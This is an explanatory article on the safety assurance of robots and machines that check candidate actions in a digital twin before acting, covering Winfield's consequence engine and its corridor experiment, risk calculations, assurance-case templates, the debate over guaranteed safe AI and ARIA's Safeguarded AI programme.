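# Safety assurance of systems that check their actions in a digital twin before acting

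## What a self-supervising system with a digital twin is

Some robots, vehicles and industrial machines simulate an action before they carry it out. Such a machine keeps a computer model of itself and its surroundings, updates the model from its own sensors, runs the intended movement in the model, and acts only if the simulated result is acceptable. Because the machine examines the situation it is actually in, it can catch hazards that no designer listed beforehand, but its safety then depends partly on a prediction.

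A digital twin is a simulation of a particular physical system and its surroundings, kept up to date with that system's sensor data. A self-supervising system checks its own candidate actions before carrying them out. A proposer, which may be a route planner, a conventional controller or an AI model, suggests the actions. A supervisor simulates each one in the twin and approves or vetoes it. The supervisor needs a safety criterion, which is the rule that sorts simulated outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable; a horizon, which is how far into the future the twin simulates an action; and a fallback, such as a controlled stop, for when it approves nothing.

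A supervisor can mistakenly approve an action that is unsafe in reality (a false approval) or block one that would have been safe (a needless veto). In *Robots with Internal Models* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield noted that a needless veto only makes the robot more cautious than necessary, while a false approval may lead it to carry out the unsafe action. For a given twin, a stricter criterion reduces false approvals but also blocks more safe actions.

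Engineers put checks between untrusted controllers and hardware before digital twins existed. They call the general approach runtime assurance, in which a monitor and a fallback keep an unverified controller safe while the system operates. The Simplex architecture is its classic form.

### Twins, simulators and a confusing name

The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* (2023), defines a twin as a digital representation of a target entity with data connections that let the physical and digital states converge "at an appropriate rate of synchronization". For a safety check, the appropriate rate depends on how quickly the entity changes. Hourly data may be enough for a twin of a bridge, but a twin of a corridor with people walking in it is out of date within a second or so. The standard does not require a twin to run simulations, which are only one of several capabilities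 it may have. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) uses a stricter definition, in which a twin must be able to predict and must inform decisions, and it treats the two-way interaction between the virtual and the physical as central.

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* (Zech and David, 2026) follows an older classification based on how data move between a machine and its model. In a digital model, people transfer the data by hand. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the machine to the model. A full digital twin adds a return path, so the model can influence the machine. An ordinary offline simulator is a digital model, because an engineer chooses the starting conditions, runs it and studies the result without changing what any machine does in the meantime. In a self-supervising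 system, the simulation starts from the machine's current state, and the return path carries the supervisor's verdict back to the machine.

An offline simulator can supply evidence about a design, but it cannot replace the live connection. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) points out that a twin calibrated once at design time and never updated becomes inaccurate when the environment changes. That is when an autonomous robot most needs the twin.

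Anyone assessing a product should therefore check what it does rather than rely on the label "digital twin". Flammini (2021), in *Digital twins as run-time predictive models for the resilience of cyber-physical systems*, notes that industrial uses of the term range from purely visual three-dimensional models to tools for predicting maintenance. A purely visual model cannot veto an action. A twin need not be elaborate, however. The National Academies conclude that its fidelity should fit its purpose, and a two-dimensional simulation may be enough for wheeled robots on a level floor.

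Self-supervision in this sense is unrelated to self-supervised learning, which trains machine-learning models using a signal that comes from the data themselves, for instance by hiding part of an image and having the model fill it in. A self-supervising system may contain no machine learning, as in the first detailed example below.

### One cycle of the check

Winfield gives the example of a wheeled robot approaching a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead. It has four candidate actions: move ahead and left, move straight ahead, move ahead and right, or stand still.

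At the start of each cycle, the robot uses its sensors to estimate where it is and where the wall and the hole are. If anything nearby is moving, the robot must also estimate that object's speed and direction. The supervisor then loads these estimates into the twin so that the simulated robot's position matches the real robot's.

Next the twin simulates the first candidate up to the horizon. The supervisor stores the outcome, resets the twin to the same starting state and repeats the process for each remaining candidate. In Winfield's illustrative figures, the robot hits the wall after 5 cm if it goes left, falls into the hole after 10 cm if it goes straight on, and covers 20 cm without incident if it goes right. It also stays safe if it stands still.

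The supervisor then applies the safety criterion, which here is that no collision occurs. Falling into the hole counts as a collision because the simulated robot hits the bottom. The supervisor vetoes two candidates and approves the other two. The robot's ordinary controller chooses between the approved ones. It picks the move to the right because that brings the robot nearer its destination, and the robot then makes that move.

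The last step, which designs often leave out, is to compare the outcome with the prediction. If the twin predicted that the robot would move forward 20 cm and it moved only 12, the floor may be slippery or a wheel may be failing, and the next verdict deserves less trust. The cycle then starts again with fresh sensor data. The speed of the cycle matters because each verdict applies to the world as it was when the robot made its estimate.

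### The consequence engine

Winfield called his version of the supervisor a consequence engine. Christian Blum built it in 2014 on e-pucks, which are small wheeled research robots. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (Blum, Winfield and Hafner, 2018) describes it in full.

The engine has a module for nearly every step of the cycle. An object tracker-localizer supplies the positions and headings of all the robots. The twin, which the paper calls the internal model, consists of a model of the robots, a copy of the robot's controller and a model of the world. It runs on Stage, an off-the-shelf robot simulator. The simulated robots run the same control code as the real ones, and the experimenters tuned the simulated sensors and motors to match the hardware. An action evaluator labels each simulated trajectory safe or dangerous. A safety logic module turns the label into a score,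 and an action selection module in the robot's own controller picks the candidate with the best score. The engine lacks the comparison step. It discards its old simulations at every update, so it has no running record of how accurate its predictions have been.

In a post on the robotics site Robohub, *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield described the engine as a governor that runs alongside the robot's controller and can only rule actions out. The scoring rule in the later paper penalises unsafe actions instead of forbidding them. Each candidate action has a base value for how well it serves the task, and if its simulated trajectory breaks the criterion, the safety logic typically subtracts 100 times the largest base value on the list. This works as a veto as long as at least one candidate is safe. If every candidate fails, they all carry the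 same penalty, and the robot takes the one that best serves its task. The rule contains no fallback for this case, although every action includes a simple infrared avoidance reflex, which remains as a last protection. A reviewer who reads that a system "rejects unsafe actions" would do well to ask what it does when every available action is unsafe.

The time available for a live check limits how many candidates it can simulate and how far ahead. The engine ran about twice a second, which left 0.5 seconds per cycle for everything. On a 2014-era laptop the simulator ran at about 600 times real time, so it could simulate 0.5 × 600 = 300 seconds in each cycle. An e-puck moves at up to about 0.1 metres per second, and Blum and his co-authors judged that it needed roughly 10 seconds of warning, or one metre of travel, to get out of another robot's way. Simulating each candidate for 10 seconds allowed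 30 candidates per cycle. In the same time, the engine could have checked 60 candidates with a 5-second horizon, or 15 with a 20-second one.

In practice the engine used far less. The candidates were destinations on a 6-by-3 grid, and the engine ignored destinations and other robots outside an "attention area" around the robot, so it ran about nine simulations per cycle. It also adjusted each candidate's horizon between 7.5 and 15 seconds. It lengthened the horizon by half after a safe result, but if the result was dangerous, it cut the horizon by a fifth and immediately reran the simulation.

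These numbers depend heavily on how simple the robots are. Winfield cites a simulation of a complex humanoid, published in 2012, that ran at about a quarter of real time on workstation-grade hardware. At that speed, half a second of computing simulates only an eighth of a second of a single candidate action. Computers have improved since, but a more detailed model still reduces the number of candidates a system can check in a given time.

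### The corridor experiment

Blum, Winfield and Hafner tested the engine in an arena 2.2 metres long and 1 metre wide, meant to resemble a hospital corridor. One e-puck had to travel 2 metres from one end to the other while five others moved around in between, representing people who are not looking where they are going. The experimenters placed those five at random, at least 0.3 metres apart, and gave each a random heading and a random fixed speed.

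The robot counted as unsafe whenever another robot was within 0.22 metres of it; walls did not count. A baseline robot drove straight for the goal and relied on its infrared sensors, which react at a range of a few centimetres. The team tested both controllers from the same starting positions and randomly swapped the six robots' roles between pairs of runs to even out hardware differences. They ran each controller 54 times with real robots and 88 times in pure simulation. The table gives the means.

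| Measure | Real, baseline | Real, engine on | Simulated, baseline | Simulated, engine on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe time (share of run) | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance covered | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Run time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Simulations per cycle | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

With real robots, the engine cut unsafe time by more than 90%, but paths were 37% longer and runs took 61% longer. All these differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), and the result is impressive for such a crowded space. The safety distance was close to the largest that still left a way through, which was just above 0.2 metres in a preliminary study.

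Unsafe time gives a safety case only limited evidence because it counts close approaches. The baseline robot was unsafe 25% of the time, but its infrared reflex generally prevented actual collisions. The experiment therefore shows that the engine kept the robot at a distance, but not that it prevented harm. The mean of 2.0% also has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so some runs were considerably worse, and an assessor would want to see them.

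The comparison between the real and simulated trials may be the most useful result in the paper. With the engine on, unsafe time in simulation was about a sixth of the real figure. The authors attribute this to using the same simulator for both the predictions and the simulated events, which left no mismatch between the twin and the world it was predicting. The baseline runs, in which the controller made no predictions, support this explanation. Unsafe time in those runs did not differ significantly between simulation and reality (22.3% against 25.2%, p = 0.30), so the simulated arena was hardly any easier than the real one, and the large gap appeared only when safety depended on prediction. Testing other supervisors against their own twins will probably also make them look safer than they are, though the factor of six is specific to this set-up.

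In 10 to 20% of the simulated trials with the engine on, a simulated robot got stuck on a wall or another robot, and the team discarded those runs. It did not filter the real runs this way. Simulated baseline robots also took 25.3 seconds to cover a distance that real ones covered in 19.6, a speed of about 0.076 metres per second against 0.098. If the engine's twin were equally slow, its forecast of a robot's position would be off by about 0.22 metres after ten seconds, which is as much as the safety distance. The cause may be how the simulated trials were run rather than the motion model, and the paper describes the simulator as accurate and well calibrated. Frequent updating would also have limited the error, since the engine started from measured positions twice a second and its forecasts improved as two robots drew closer.

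The set-up also removed the two hardest parts of the twin's job, which are locating the other robots and predicting their behaviour. A commercial motion-capture system tracked reflective markers on every robot and supplied their positions almost without noise. A robot at work would have to estimate positions from its own sensors, and that computation would compete with the simulation for processor time. The engine could also predict the other five robots' behaviour exactly, because it ran their actual control code. No such code exists for people. Blum and his co-authors say that the experiment is a proof of concept, not an engineering solution, and that the gap between the two is particularly large for a crowd in a museum. They add that only one robot had an engine. Two robots with engines might dodge back and forth like pedestrians meeting on a pavement, since each would expect the other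 to keep going. The 2.0% is best read as what this method achieves when perception is nearly perfect and everyone else is predictable. The figure would presumably be higher in a real corridor, but the experiment does not show by how much.

### From small-scale models to present machines

The idea is much older than the computers that could run it. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later coined the term "Popperian creatures" for animals that reject bad actions internally before trying them. Winfield and his colleagues considered their engine a simple artificial example.

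Control engineers had meanwhile used internal models for decades, but these were typically equations for the machine alone that treated the outside world only as a disturbance. A four-legged robot that Bongard and colleagues described in 2006 simulated its body to learn to walk again after damage, but had no model of its environment. In the same year, Vaughan and Zuluaga simulated both a robot and its environment. Winfield credits them with perhaps the first experimental demonstration of a robot using such a model to avoid unsafe actions.

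The term "digital twin" comes from a separate line of industrial work. Zech and David trace the concept to the simulators of NASA's Apollo programme, which used incoming data to evaluate a spacecraft's health. They then follow it through product life-cycle management to a 2010 NASA roadmap that gave the first formal definition. Those twins mostly provided information to people. In 2021, Flammini described how a twin could instead be part of an automatic loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, and test "what-if" options in real time, an approach similar to that of Winfield's robots.

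Machine tools are the clearest commercial example. A computer-controlled milling machine calculates its axis positions slightly in advance. In a system that Siemens sells, those positions go first to a digital twin, which calculates how much material the tool will have removed and checks for collisions between the machine, the tool, the workpiece and the clamps. The positions reach the motors only after this check, so there is still time to stop. The Japanese manufacturer Okuma describes a similar product, whose model runs milliseconds ahead of the real axes. Both descriptions come from the sellers. The task suits the method unusually well because the geometry is known in advance, nothing in the enclosure moves on its own, and stopping is nearly always a safe fallback.

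NASA's Perseverance rover uses a related check on Mars. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) explains that its navigation software ranks candidate paths and then tests whether the highest-ranked ones are safe. This takes less computation than the consequence engine's method, which simulates candidates before scoring them. The hazards NASA JPL lists include drops of more than 35 cm for a wheel and terrain that comes too close to the rover's belly. WDRB reports that the software looks up to 15 metres ahead. It is debatable whether the rover has a digital twin in the full sense, because its processor was too slow to simulate exactly how the vehicle would settle on rough ground. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) describes the method used instead, which computes conservative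 bounds on clearance, tilt and suspension angles. These bounds reduce the number of unsafe paths the rover approves but also make it reject some passable ones.

Automatic systems that keep aircraft from flying into the ground also act on a predicted flight path. Researchers have extended this kind of check to robot arms and AI-run laboratories. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) requires every execution to pass a simulation first, and *Self-Building Labs* (2026) validates whole workflows in a twin. The sterility-testing robot in *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) simulates the expected outcome of its actions beforehand, chiefly to leave an audit trail. In *D-World* (2026), an AI agent writes the twin from camera images and lists which quantities are uncertain.

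The proposer is also changing. In *CoEnv* (2026), a language model writes the programs that move several robot arms on a tabletop. Each program first runs in a digital twin, and the system sends a trajectory to the hardware only after checking the whole volume the arms will sweep through. According to the paper, this reduces the risk but does not remove it. The experiments also used human supervision, barriers around the workspace and emergency stops, and the paper recommends the same precautions for any deployment.

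## The safety argument and its premises

A safety case for a self-supervising system has to support the claim that, in a stated environment, the actions the system carries out cause harm at less than a stated rate. For a delivery robot in a hospital, the claim might be that in the ground-floor corridors, on dry floors, among people moving at up to 2 metres per second, the robot injures someone less than once in 50,000 operating hours. (All figures for this robot are illustrative.) An assessor can check such a claim by asking whether the floors are ever wet, what counts as an injury and where the rate comes from. The statement that the robot tests every move in its digital twin describes a mechanism, but not how well it works. The claim also covers everything the robot does, so an injury from an emergency stop counts as much as one from an approved movement.

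In principle, the developer could measure the injury rate by running the robot and counting injuries. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That inference is fairly weak, because a vehicle that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. By the same rule, the hospital robot would have to run for 150,000 hours without an injury, or 17 years continuously. The result might also not last, since, as the paper points out, human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. The developer could instead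 derive the rate from smaller claims that can be tested separately.

### What has to be true

The top claim depends on seven premises. The first is that the robot's estimate of its situation is accurate enough. If the sensors miss a person standing behind a trolley, the twin will not include that person, and even a perfect simulation will approve a path through them. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a perfect model of physics is not enough for safety, because its predictions also depend on the starting conditions. The evidence for this premise is a comparison of the robot's estimates with independent measurements, made in the lighting and crowding of the real corridors. It should report missed objects separately from position errors, since a safety margin can absorb an error of 5 cm but not a missing person. The e-puck experiment did not test this premise, because motion capture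 supplied the positions.

The real outcome of an action must also fall within the range of predicted outcomes that the supervisor checked, though the twin's predictions do not have to be exact. The evidence for this premise is a record of predictions against outcomes throughout the validity domain, the range of conditions in which the developer has measured and bounded the twin's error. If real outcomes fall outside the checked range, the supervisor can approve movements that end in collisions.

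Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this kind of error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an action that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A 10-second horizon in steps of 0.1 seconds gives n = 100, so an ε of 0.0001 guarantees a probability of about 99%. That is too low for a robot that goes through 360 such periods an hour. To keep the harm rate below 0.00002 an hour using this bound alone, the model could be wrong no more than once in 50,000 hours, which is as hard to demonstrate as the original claim. But the bound is pessimistic, because it treats every modelling error as harmful.

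The safety criterion must capture the harms that matter. If it leaves one out, the supervisor will approve actions that cause that harm, however accurate the twin is. A criterion that covers only collisions would let the hospital robot park across a fire exit. The evidence that the criterion is adequate is a hazard analysis, supported by accident and near-miss records, that traces each hazard to part of the criterion or to some other protection. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may track it well in normal situations but fail when a system optimises against it. For instance, a planner that favours short journeys will tend to find movements that only just satisfy a minimum-distance rule. They also note that a criterion can be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. A collision is easier to define than the correct output for every image a camera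 might record.

The verdict must arrive in time. A person walking at 2 metres per second covers a metre in the half-second the e-puck engine took for each cycle, so a late verdict may apply to a corridor that has already changed. The developer should time the whole chain, from sensor reading to motor command, on the real hardware under its heaviest load, and use the worst result rather than the average. The system also needs a rule for when no verdict arrives, because if it carries on by default, a slow computer has the same effect as a false approval.

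A veto must then stop the action. Testers can issue vetoes at awkward moments, such as halfway through a movement. Engineers can also inspect the wiring and software for any route that lets a command reach the motors without approval. If such a route exists, an action may go ahead even after the check has correctly rejected it. The e-puck engine had such a gap when every candidate action was unsafe.

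A safe fallback must always exist, because without one the supervisor can correctly reject every candidate action and still fail to prevent harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving self-driving car, whose controller cannot safely be switched off unless a trustworthy backup can bring the car to a safe state. For the hospital robot, the fallback is usually a controlled stop. The evidence would include braking tests with the heaviest load on the most slippery floor allowed, and an analysis showing that no approved action leaves the robot somewhere it cannot stop safely.

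Finally, the supervisor must not add more danger than it removes. Its sudden stops can cause rear-end collisions, its simulations can take processor time from other safety functions, and staff who trust it may walk closer to the robot. A failure analysis of the supervisor and trials with it switched on and off can reveal these effects.

### The risk sum

Suppose the hospital robot's proposer makes one unsafe proposal every 1,000 hours (0.001 an hour) and the supervisor falsely approves 1.5% of them. The robot would then take 0.001 × 0.015 = 0.000015 harmful actions an hour, or about one every 67,000 hours, which meets the target of 0.00002 an hour. Errors in the state estimate, the twin or the criterion would raise the 1.5%.

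This calculation assumes that every veto works and that every fallback is harmless. Suppose instead that 0.2% of vetoes arrive too late or fail to stop the motors. Suppose also that the supervisor stops the robot needlessly once every two hours, and that one stop in 100,000 injures someone, perhaps a nurse walking close behind.

| Source of harm | Calculation | Harmful events per hour |
|---|---|---|
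| False approvals | 0.001 × 0.015 | 0.000015 |
| Failed vetoes | 0.001 × 0.985 × 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| Needless fallbacks | 0.5 × 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| Total | | 0.000022 |

The robot now misses its target. The sum leaves out stops that follow correct vetoes, which are too rare here to matter. It also leaves out any other hazard that the supervisor introduces, which would need a separate term. The sum is cautious in counting every unsafe action as harmful, since some would be near misses.

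Tightening the criterion can make the system less safe. If a stricter criterion cut false approvals to 1% but raised needless stops to two an hour, false approvals would contribute 0.000010 and needless stops 0.000020, and the total would rise to 0.000032. A stricter check helps only while the harm it prevents exceeds the harm from the extra fallbacks.

### When the proposer and supervisor err together

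Multiplying 0.001 by 0.015 gives the right answer only if the 1.5% applies to the unsafe proposals that this proposer makes in service. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, their combined failure rate is at most 1/n², provided the failures are independent. The failures of a proposer and a supervisor that use the same camera are not independent. If the camera does not register a glass door, the proposer will plan a path through it and the supervisor will not detect the door.

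Suppose a tester obtained the 1.5% by testing the supervisor on randomly chosen dangerous movements, but in service 20% of unsafe proposals come from sensing errors that the supervisor shares. The supervisor approves all of these and 1.5% of the rest, so its real false approval rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.015 = 21.2%. That produces 0.000212 harmful actions an hour, 14 times the original estimate. Even if shared errors caused only 1% of unsafe proposals, the rate would rise to about 2.5%, and false approvals alone would cause the system to miss the target.

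The false approval rate therefore depends on both the proposer and the supervisor. A developer who replaces the proposer has to measure it again, even if the supervisor is unchanged.

### Setting out the assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It consists of a top claim, the context that limits it, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for those smaller claims. Writing these down lets others challenge the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that industries with probabilistic safety assessment already require developers to state the premises behind their risk figures, so that regulators can dispute them.

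The TEA-DT project's *Safety Argument Pattern*, a 2024 workshop draft hosted by the Alan Turing Institute, is a template for arguing that a digital twin "is safe for use in its intended operational environment". The context for this top claim covers the system's purpose, environment and uses, applicable regulations, and assumptions about users and external systems. Four lines of argument support the claim: system safety, component safety, fair impacts and continuous monitoring. The table adapts the template to the hospital robot.

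| Part of the case | Content for the hospital robot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The robot injures someone less than once in 50,000 hours | The risk sum |
| Context | Ground-floor corridors, dry floors, people moving at up to 2 m/s | Site survey, measured walking speeds |
| System safety | The criterion or another protection covers every known hazard | Hazard analysis, accident records |
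| Component safety | Sensors, twin, veto and brakes perform as the risk sum assumes | Sensor trials, prediction logs, timing and braking tests |
| Fair impacts | Wheelchair users and children are as safe as walking adults | Separate false approval rates for each group |
| Monitoring | The robot stops if the twin no longer matches reality | Trials with altered floors, loads and wheels |

The top claim had to change from the twin to the machine that acts on its verdict, because a twin cannot hurt anyone by itself. The line on fair impacts belongs in the safety case because an average can hide a serious weakness. A twin that predicts walking adults well and wheelchair users badly could have an acceptable false approval rate overall while giving wheelchair users little protection.

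Under the template, monitoring involves setting thresholds for model drift and sending automated alerts when the model crosses them. An alert may be enough for a twin that advises an engineer. For a robot that acts every half-second, the case must also show that the robot stops by itself. The template has no specific claims about late verdicts, failed vetoes or the existence of a fallback. The TEA-DT project advises reviewers to assume that many relevant claims are missing, and that advice is correct for a self-supervising system.

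### How much credit the twin deserves

Engineers disagree about how much of the risk reduction a safety case may attribute to the twin. One side holds that a model-based check can be the basis for the safety claim. The most general version of this view is "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed for AI systems of all kinds. In their proposal, a world model describes how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model.

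In a self-supervising machine, the twin is the world model, the safety criterion is the specification, and the supervisor acts as the verifier. The match is loose, however, because the proposal requires a quantitative guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. At level 8, the developer must at least know how much of the range of possible situations the check has not covered. A supervisor that simulates each candidate once, as the e-puck engine does, provides no such figure.

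The argument for relying on a model is strongest where a simple device could not recognise the danger. A proximity sensor can detect a person near a robot arm, but it cannot predict that the load the arm is about to lift will swing into a shelf. A device that only cuts the power also cannot protect an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight. A model also lets the machine do more, because the model can distinguish a person walking towards the machine from one walking away, whereas a fixed exclusion zone treats them the same.

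The other side comes from functional safety, the engineering tradition behind protective systems in machinery and process plants. Its engineers prefer simple, independent protection, such as a laser scanner that cuts power to the motors when anything comes too close. The scanner has its own sensor and circuit, so it works the same way whatever the planner's output. Engineers can list most of the ways it could fail, design it so that most failures cause a stop, and test the rest. They have to assume how fast people approach, but they don't have to predict what each person will do. On this view, the twin is a useful addition because it steers the robot around people before the scanner has to intervene, but the machine should still be acceptably safe if every one of the twin's checks gives the wrong result.

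A larger risk reduction takes more evidence to support. The hospital robot makes 0.001 unsafe proposals an hour and is allowed 0.00002 injuries an hour, so its protection must stop all but one in 50 unsafe proposals. Leaving aside failed vetoes and needless stops, the supervisor could do this alone with a false approval rate of 2%. Testing it on about 150 representative unsafe proposals without a false approval would support that rate with 95% confidence. A machine that could kill several people might need its risk reduced by a factor of 10,000, which would require 30,000 representative proposals by the same method. Collecting that many realistic examples, including the shared errors, would be very hard. A developer could instead claim a factor of 10 for the twin and 1,000 for a scanner, but multiplying those factors again assumes independence, so the two would need separate sensors.

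In *RAI Digital Twin*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, the twin assesses an AI system's decisions during operation and warns the system or its user before a harmful one takes effect. It can also work with a switch that turns the AI component off. CSIRO lists the limited quality of the simulation as a drawback.

The functional-safety position seems right where a simple device can catch the hazard, because the safety case for the device rests on fewer premises, all of them easier to test. The safety argument needs to rely on the twin only for hazards that no such device can catch. For those, the developer must prove that the twin's predictions are good enough.

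### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have focused on that problem. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the proposal only moves the difficulty, since its supporters must now show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather they spent the time directly analysing what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a good answer to someone who prefers testing alone, because test results also depend on unstated assumptions. It is less convincing against functional safety, because relying on a scanner requires far fewer assumptions than relying on a simulated corridor.

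Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is much too large for formal verification tools. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, agrees that verifying current large models directly is unlikely to be practical. In his version, a "gatekeeper" checks a proof that each proposed solution is safe, without examining the AI model. A supervisor that vets actions from any proposer also avoids the need to verify the proposer itself.

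Another co-author, Nora Ammann (2025), defends the world model in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that it must be sound but need not be precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact value, and that may be enough for a safety guarantee. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could happen and usually for more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, with a set of possible behaviours for each person. The verifier would then have to show that the action is safe for every behaviour in the set.

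One critic, who attended the workshop that produced the proposal, replied under Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind were feasible. The hospital corridor shows why someone might think so. A person who can walk at 2 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 20 metres after 10 seconds. A supervisor that allowed for every possibility over that period would reject nearly every movement, so its guarantee would be sound but useless. Over half a second, the same person can move only a metre, and the check becomes practical. Ammann argues that guarantees over short periods are enough if the check ensures that a backup controller can still recover the system, which makes the backup controller at least as important as the forecast. She cites a design called Black-Box Simplex as an example.

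The same critic supported monitoring the system during operation, but said it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor can detect when it is wrong. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind whose simulation represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The approximation is good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no certified error bound. A monitor could compare the simulation's predictions with real data and switch to a backup controller if they diverged. Another commenter pointed out that "guaranteed" is still a misleading word for a system that needs this protection.

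Ammann concedes that the approach suits well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains better than problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, a milling machine in a closed cabinet is a much better candidate for a model-based safety claim than a robot in a hospital corridor.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The critic who replied to Ammann also dismissed the proposal as "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way. Many of those projects belonged to Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple set up the programme to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees.

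The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the next stage of its machine-learning strand because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities it needed. He also widened the programme's toolkit, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to include software and hardware verification. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that £18 million went from machine learning to these tools. She also judges that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely.

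Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems, but existing first-phase projects will run to completion. One of them models pharmaceutical supply chains, a very different task from checking a robot's next movement.

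ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and does not say that guarantees for physical systems proved impossible. Even so, the demonstration critics wanted is now less likely to come from this programme, at least for machines that move among people. The best precedent Ammann cites is HACMS, an American military research programme whose formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that engineers can verify the code that carries out a veto, but it does not show whether a twin can predict the physical world.

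In the thesis, physical systems are a later aim. One possibility it describes is that engineers certify a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller as a single system. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

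## How the supervisor comes to approve a harmful action

A flaw at any stage from sensing to actuation can lead the supervisor to approve a harmful action. For example, if the forecast horizon is too short, the forecast can end before the harm occurs.

The table lists six other causes for the hospital robot. A developer can reuse the table for another machine by keeping the causes and replacing the examples.

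| Cause | Example | Visible symptom | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale or wrong state | The robot steers around the place where a nurse stood 0.3 seconds ago | Position errors that grow with the other object's speed | Time-stamp readings at the sensor; assume the worst or stop when they are too old |
| Changed parameters | Worn tyres and a full load lengthen the stopping distance | Errors in the same direction at every stop, growing over weeks or changing with the load | Re-estimate the parameters; validate the updated twin before using it |
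| Missing object or physical effect | The twin contains no glass door | Unpredicted contact or motor load, often in the same place | Treat unobserved space as occupied; add a different type of sensor |
| People who react | A visitor notices the robot and steps back into its path | Good forecasts of people while the robot is parked, poor ones when it moves near them | Check several possible reactions; run trials with people |
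| Omitted harm | The robot parks across a fire exit | Complaints or injuries although the predictions were accurate | Hazard analysis, incident reviews, separate protection |
| Altered command | A speed limiter slows the robot halfway through an approved crossing | The measured movement differs from the approved command | Check the final command just before the motors; give each approval an expiry time |

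### Wrong states and changed parameters

Old data, like a late verdict, matter because people have moved in the meantime. A less obvious problem is that the twin combines readings of different ages into a situation that never existed. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) describes a control system that chooses which data centre runs each computing job and tests every plan in a twin first. Its power meters might update every 30 seconds, its grid carbon intensity figures every five minutes and its water readings every hour.

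Cruzes proposes that the system's response to old data depend on what is being measured. For a quantity that changes slowly, such as outdoor temperature, the system substitutes a forecast with a wider range of uncertainty. For a safety-critical quantity, such as available power, it uses a pessimistic value, for instance the lowest reading of the past hour. If no safe substitute exists, it stops planning until fresh data arrive. Waiting is usually harmless in a data centre, where jobs can stay where they are, but a moving robot would have to brake.

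Fresh data can also be wrong. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a chemical plant in which language-model agents propose responses to faults. One of the faults makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. A controller set to keep the reading at the normal 3.0 bar will push the true pressure towards 4.2 bar, above the 4.0-bar limit at which the first pressure interlock, an automatic protective override, takes effect. The simulated interlocks use the true pressure, so the faulty sensor cannot disable them. A real plant would need a separate sensor to get the same protection.

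Even with a correct starting state, the twin's forecast will be wrong if the machine or the floor has changed. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs at least about 0.19 metres to stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6. If someone has just mopped the floor and the coefficient is 0.3, the robot needs at least 0.38 metres. A twin that still uses the dry value will approve a movement that leaves 0.3 metres to stop before an obstacle, and the robot will hit it.

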